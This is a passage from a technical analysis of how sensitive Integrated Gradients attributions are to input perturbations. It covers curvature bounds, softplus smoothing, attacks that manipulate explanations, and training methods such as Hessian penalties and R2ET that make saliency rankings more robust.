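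For a small perturbation $\delta$ of the input, write $\bar g$ for the average gradient along the path and $L$ for the largest Hessian norm. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the absolute changes of all the attributions added together:

$$\sum_i |\text{change}_i| \le \Big(\|\bar g\| + \tfrac12 L\|\Delta\|\Big)\,\|\delta\| .$$

For a perturbation of finite size, each quantity in the brackets must be its largest value as the input moves from $x$ to $x+\delta$. $L$ must therefore cover the whole triangle between the old path and the new one.

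The curvature term, $\tfrac12L\|\Delta\|\|\delta\|$, equals the quadrature bound, $L\|\Delta\|^2/(2n)$, when the perturbation is as long as one step. With 300 steps on the path of length 194 from black to mid-grey, a step is about 0.65 long. Changing each of the image's 150,528 values by 8/255, which is hard to see, moves the image by 12.2, or about 19 steps, so at the same $L$ the curvature term is about 19 times the quadrature bound.

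The gradient term remains even without curvature. For the linear function $F(z_1,z_2)=100z_1-100z_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the attributions are 100 and −100 at $(1,1)$ and 101 and −101 at $(1.01,1.01)$, although the output is zero at both points. Each attribution changes 100 times as much as its input, but this is a change of only 1% and the ranking stays the same, so whether the explanations count as inconsistent depends on the measure.

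### An exact explanation that collapses

A single ReLU unit, $F(z_1,z_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1-z_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, gives a much worse case. At the input $(1,0.99)$, the unit is active on the whole path after the baseline, so the gradient there is $(1,-1)$ and the attributions are 1 and −0.99. At $(1,1.01)$, the unit is inactive on the whole path, so both attributions are 0.

A one-step right Riemann sum is exact in both cases, but the explanation vanishes when the input changes by 0.02 and the output by 0.01.

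The Hessian is zero on both paths, so measuring curvature along them does not reveal the inconsistency. The explanations differ because the crease $z_1=z_2$ lies between the paths and runs through the baseline. Quadrature error depends on how the gradient changes along a path, whereas consistency depends on how it changes between neighbouring paths.

The bias-free networks that Hesse and colleagues tested have this weakness throughout. With a zero baseline, the gradient is constant along each path, so when the input crosses a crease and its gradient jumps, the gradient along the entire path jumps too. In an ordinary ReLU network, a path usually crosses a crease at an angle, so a small change in the input shifts the crossing point slightly and the attributions change gradually.

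Replacing ReLU with softplus at $\beta=10$ makes the explanation more stable. The first attribution now falls from 0.5125 at $(1,0.99)$ to 0.4875 at $(1,1.01)$, as the sensitivity formula predicts. Between the two inputs, the mixed second derivative is close to −2.5, the average of $\alpha$ is one half, and the second feature moves by 0.02, so the formula gives a change of about $-2.5\times\tfrac12\times0.02=-0.025$.

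But the softplus attributions are for a different model. In the ReLU model, the first feature's attribution is 1 on one side of the crease and 0 on the other, while in the softplus model it is about half on both sides. A sharper softplus makes the explanation unstable again. At $\beta=1000$, the first attribution falls from 0.93 to 0.07 between the same two inputs.

### When the baseline moves too

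Some methods compute a new baseline for each input. If the input moves by $\delta$ and the baseline by $\delta'$, the attribution of feature $i$ changes by approximately

$$(\delta_i-\delta_i')\,\bar g_i + \Delta_i\int_0^1\big[H\big(\alpha\delta+(1-\alpha)\delta'\big)\big]_i\,d\alpha .$$

If the baseline keeps a fixed distance and direction from the input, $\delta'=\delta$ and the gradient term disappears. The curvature term loses its factor $\alpha$, so its bound doubles for a path of the same length. A baseline found by a search may jump when the input barely moves, which makes $\delta'$ much larger than $\delta$. The total attribution can also change even if the model's output at the input stays the same, because its output at the baseline may change.

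The direction of the path can matter as much as the model. In the earlier example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1-z_2)$, if the baseline moves with the input and stays at $x-(0.25,-0.25)$, the path now meets the crease at a right angle.

| | Baseline $(0,0)$ | Baseline $x-(0.25,-0.25)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact attributions at $(1,0.99)$ | 1 and −0.99 | 0.005 and 0.005 |
| Exact attributions at $(1,1.01)$ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
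| One-step right sum at $(1,0.99)$ | 1 and −0.99 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The new baseline makes the exact explanation consistent, but one step gives 50 times the correct values. With the zero baseline, one step gives the exact values, but the explanation collapses. A small quadrature error is therefore no evidence of consistency. In the last row, the one-step values fall from 0.25 to 0 while the exact values fall by only 0.005, so using too few steps can also make a stable explanation look unstable.

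### The curvature theorem of 2019

The usual source for the link between curvature and consistency is a theorem by Dombrowski and colleagues. It concerns the direction of the gradient, $n(x)=\nabla F(x)/\|\nabla F(x)\|$, at two nearby points $p$ and $q$ where a softplus network has the same output:

$$\|n(p)-n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\;d(p,q) \le \beta\, C\; d(p,q).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest absolute principal curvature, near $p$, of the surface of constant output. The distance $d(p,q)$ is the length of the shortest curve from $p$ to $q$ within that surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights.

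The proof bounds the Hessian by $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights. The theorem also requires the gradient's norm to stay above some positive minimum, and together these bounds limit the principal curvatures. The gradient's direction then turns by at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ per unit of distance along the route.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that a smaller $\beta$ lowers the limit on how far the gradient can turn. They also conclude that two images that are close in a straight line can still have very different explanations if the surface between them is so curved that the route along it is long.

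The theorem doesn't apply to Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients from the whole path. Most points on the path lie on other surfaces of constant output, whose curvature may be different. When the input moves along its own surface, the other points may leave theirs. The theorem also leaves out the gradient's length, which affects the average.

The softplus version of the earlier example, $s_\beta(z_1-z_2)$, shows the difference. Its surfaces of constant output are straight lines, so the principal curvature is zero at every $\beta$ and the gradient's direction never changes. Yet at $\beta=1000$ the first attribution fell from 0.93 to 0.07. The theorem still holds here, but it doesn't cover the small change in output or the change in the gradient's length.

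The follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, has a bound that fits better. Along any curve between two inputs, whether or not the output stays constant, the gradient changes by at most the largest Hessian norm times the length of the curve. The point at $\alpha$ moves by $\alpha\delta$, so the gradient there changes by at most $\alpha L\|\delta\|$. Averaging this over the path and multiplying by the displacements gives the curvature term derived above. We still have to add the gradient term, because the paper's bound is for plain gradient explanations, which have no displacement factor.

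### Manipulated explanations

Dombrowski and colleagues also showed that explanations can be unstable in practice. They altered 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients, on a VGG-16 network. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals, and the network classified all of them as before, with a median change of about 0.001 in the vector of class probabilities. But their explanation maps closely resembled those of unrelated images.

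For Integrated Gradients, they used a zero baseline and 30 steps, after checking that the attributions roughly added up to the output. That check covers only the total, so part of the altered images' effect might come from errors in the 30-step sum. Recomputing the maps with many more steps would show how much the exact attributions had moved.

As a remedy, they computed the explanations on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, which left the original network's predictions unchanged. Softplus with a $\beta$ of about 1 worked well. The explanation maps of the manipulated images became more like the original maps, and the smoothed explanations were harder to manipulate for all six methods.

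A second theorem shows that, for a network with one unit, the softplus gradient equals the average ReLU gradient over randomly shifted copies of the input. This explains why the softplus model gave the first feature about one half in the earlier example, where the ReLU model gave 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The smoothed explanation describes a neighbourhood of the input, which may be useful, but it doesn't give the ReLU model's gradient at the input itself. The equality holds only for one layer, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that in deeper networks, using softplus and averaging ReLU gradients over shifted inputs give visually similar maps.

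### Training networks with less curvature

Smoothing only the explanation leaves a mismatch between the model that predicts and the model that a user explains. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* avoids this by training smoother networks from the start. It tests three techniques:

- Weight decay keeps the weights small during training. The paper proves that products of the weights' norms limit the Hessian.
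- Softplus with a small $\beta$ limits the second derivative of each unit.
- A Hessian penalty adds the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the sum of its squared entries) to the training loss. Computing the whole Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so the method estimates the norm from random vectors. A single vector gave a relative error of about 6%.

The experiments used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They measured the Pearson correlation between the explanation maps before and after adding random noise to the 10,000 test images. The table gives results for plain gradients and noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range.

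| Weight decay | Activation | Hessian penalty | Accuracy | Correlation | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ReLU | none | 85.75% | 0.32 | – |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | none | 88.63% | 0.45 | – |
| 0.005 | ReLU | none | 86.10% | 0.62 | – |
| 0.01 | ReLU | none | 81.41% | 0.64 | – |
| 0.0005 | softplus, $\beta=10$ | none | 88.84% | 0.49 | 91.7 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, $\beta=1$ | none | 86.80% | 0.63 | 28.5 |
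| 0.0005 | softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0.0001 | 86.54% | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0.01 | 82.72% | 0.90 | 0.4 |

Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and consistency. With weight decay and softplus, the Hessian penalty raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.88 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. A penalty 100 times stronger lowered accuracy by another 3.8 points and raised the correlation only to 0.90.

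In the paper, the correlation for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.53 with the original network to 0.82 with one that combines all three techniques. This is good evidence that such training makes Integrated Gradients steadier, but it doesn't show how much each technique contributed.

Integrated Gradients was steadier than the plain gradient in the original network, with a correlation of 0.53 against 0.32. Multiplying the gradient by the input raised the correlation to 0.44, so more than half of the advantage may come from the displacement, which the noise hardly changes, and the rest from averaging along the path. The maps use absolute values, so the comparison ignores sign changes.

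The Hessian norm alone does not predict consistency. One softplus network with strong weight decay had a norm of 5.4 and a correlation of 0.66. Another, with no weight decay and a weak Hessian penalty, had a norm of 21.5 but a higher correlation of 0.73. A likely reason is that weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the curvature. Pearson's correlation ignores overall scale, so it should depend on how much the gradient changes relative to its size.

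The value of $\beta$ is an even less direct measure. A network with $\beta=10$ computes the same function as one with $\beta=1$ whose first-layer weights are ten times as large and whose last-layer weights are a tenth as large, with the biases rescaled to match. Training could therefore undo the smoothing by changing the weights, but in these experiments it did not, and the typical size of the weights hardly varied with $\beta$.

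For ReLU networks, the paper proves a separate bound for routes along which the output stays constant. The squared change in the gradient is at most the number of kinks on the route times the squared product of the weight norms. The same product limits the length of the gradient at every point, so the squared change is always at most four times the squared product, and the theorem adds nothing for routes with four or more kinks. It still makes sense that smaller weights reduce the largest possible change, since they reduce the largest possible gradient. Adversarial training, which leaves fewer linear pieces near an image, might also help.

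Random noise is a milder test than a deliberate attack. To first order, the average squared change in the gradient under such noise is proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian, which is what the penalty reduces. An attacker can instead choose the direction in which the gradient changes fastest. These results therefore show that explanations are more consistent on average, but not how well the training protects them against deliberate manipulation.

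### UNI under attack

Choi and colleagues tested deliberate perturbations. They searched for the perturbation that altered the attributions most while changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 and keeping the predicted class the same. They compared the attributions before and after the attack using Spearman's rank correlation and the share of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels that stayed in the top 1,000.

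| Model | Rank correlation, UNI | Rank correlation, Integrated Gradients | Top-1,000 overlap, UNI | Top-1,000 overlap, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.271 | 0.088 | 37.3% | 20.0% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.302 | 0.009 | 39.4% | 17.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.292 | 0.010 | 34.8% | 15.0% |
| VGG-16 | 0.290 | 0.143 | 35.7% | 25.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.319 | 0.018 | 40.7% | 17.1% |
| Swin-T | 0.271 | 0.088 | 37.3% | 20.0% |

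The rows for ResNet-18 and Swin-T are identical in both published tables, including the columns for three other methods. Two networks this different are unlikely to agree to the last digit in ten results, so one row is probably a copying mistake. If so, the tables have results for five models, and it isn't clear whether the repeated row describes ResNet-18 or Swin-T.

UNI did better than Integrated Gradients in every row. It was still far from consistent, because about 60% or more of the top pixels dropped out of the top 1,000.

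Low curvature is only one possible explanation for the difference, since UNI also has a much shorter path and a baseline that changes with the image. The theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues gives UNI no advantage, because UNI explains the same unsmoothed model as the other methods.

The sensitivity formula doesn't clearly favour UNI either. A short path reduces the factor $\|\Delta\|$ in the curvature term but needs larger gradients for the same rise in confidence. If the confidence rises by 0.8 over a distance of 0.25, the average gradient must have a norm of at least 3.2. Over a distance of 194, a norm of about 0.004 is enough.

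The attack also moves the image much farther than the length of UNI's path. If both limits refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, changing every value by 8/255 moves the image by 12.2, or 49 times the distance to its baseline. The attacked image and its new baseline lie in a different region from the old ones, so low curvature within 0.25 of the original image is little evidence of low curvature there.

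An attack that ignores how UNI's baseline changes when the image is perturbed would be weaker against UNI than against a method with a fixed baseline. A fairer test would use an attack that accounts for this change and, like the curvature measurements suggested earlier, include random baselines at the same distance.

### Gaps between features

Low curvature can't guarantee a stable feature ranking, which users need if they look only at the most important features. The linear function $z_1+z_2$ has no curvature, but with a zero baseline, moving the input from $(1,0.999)$ to $(1,1.001)$ reverses the order of the two attributions because they were almost tied.

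Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, make this argument about plain gradients. In their example, one altered map is closer to the original in overall distance than another, but it keeps only 36% of the top 50 pixels, while the other keeps 92%.

The gap between two features is the difference between their gradients. A perturbation no longer than $\epsilon$ can change this gap by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest value of $\|H_i-H_j\|$ in the neighbourhood, where $H_i$ is row $i$ of the Hessian. If the gap is larger than that bound, the perturbation can't change the order of the two features. A narrow gap can therefore be enough when curvature is low, while high curvature may require a wider one.

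Chen and colleagues prove a related lower bound on "thickness", the average gap on the lines between the input and its perturbed versions. Their proposition says the thickness is at least the gap at the input minus $\tfrac12\epsilon\|H_i-H_j\|$, with the Hessians taken only at the input. As printed, this bound can fail when the curvature is higher nearby. For $s_\beta(z_1-z_2)$ with $\beta=1000$, the gap at $(1,0.99)$ is almost 2 and the Hessian there is tiny, so the bound is nearly 2 for $\epsilon=0.02$. However, the average gap on the line to $(1,1.01)$ is 1. The bound should use the largest Hessian difference in the neighbourhood. The example also shows that even a very wide gap at the input gives no protection near a sharp bend.

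Their training method, R2ET, rewards wide gaps between the top features and the others and penalises the Hessian norm. The table gives the percentage of top features that stayed at the top under an attack on the ranking. It counts the top 8 features for the tabular data sets (Adult, Bank and COMPAS) and the top 50 for the image sets (MNIST and CIFAR-10) and graph sets (ADHD and BP).

| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP |
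|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 69.4 |
| Softplus | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 | 68.7 |
| Hessian penalty only | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Gaps only | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 70.9 |
| Gaps and Hessian penalty | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that minimising the Hessian norm alone is not enough. The results on the three tabular datasets support this, because the Hessian penalty alone did slightly worse than ordinary training on all of them. On the other four datasets it did clearly better than ordinary training, and on MNIST it almost matched the combined method. Softplus, which also reduces curvature, was best on COMPAS. The Hessian penalty was best on BP, although the resulting model was less accurate than one of the R2ET variants.

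Some version of R2ET scored best on the other five datasets. On CIFAR-10, the best version compares only the features closest to the cut-off. It scored 78.0 with the Hessian penalty and 77.7 without it. Reducing curvature alone scored 77.1, so widening the gaps near the cut-off worked about as well on this dataset.

Chen and colleagues report similar conclusions for Integrated Gradients. By the same reasoning, two features are guaranteed to keep their order in its rankings if the difference between their attributions is larger than the most a perturbation could change it. That maximum change depends on both the gradient term and the curvature term.
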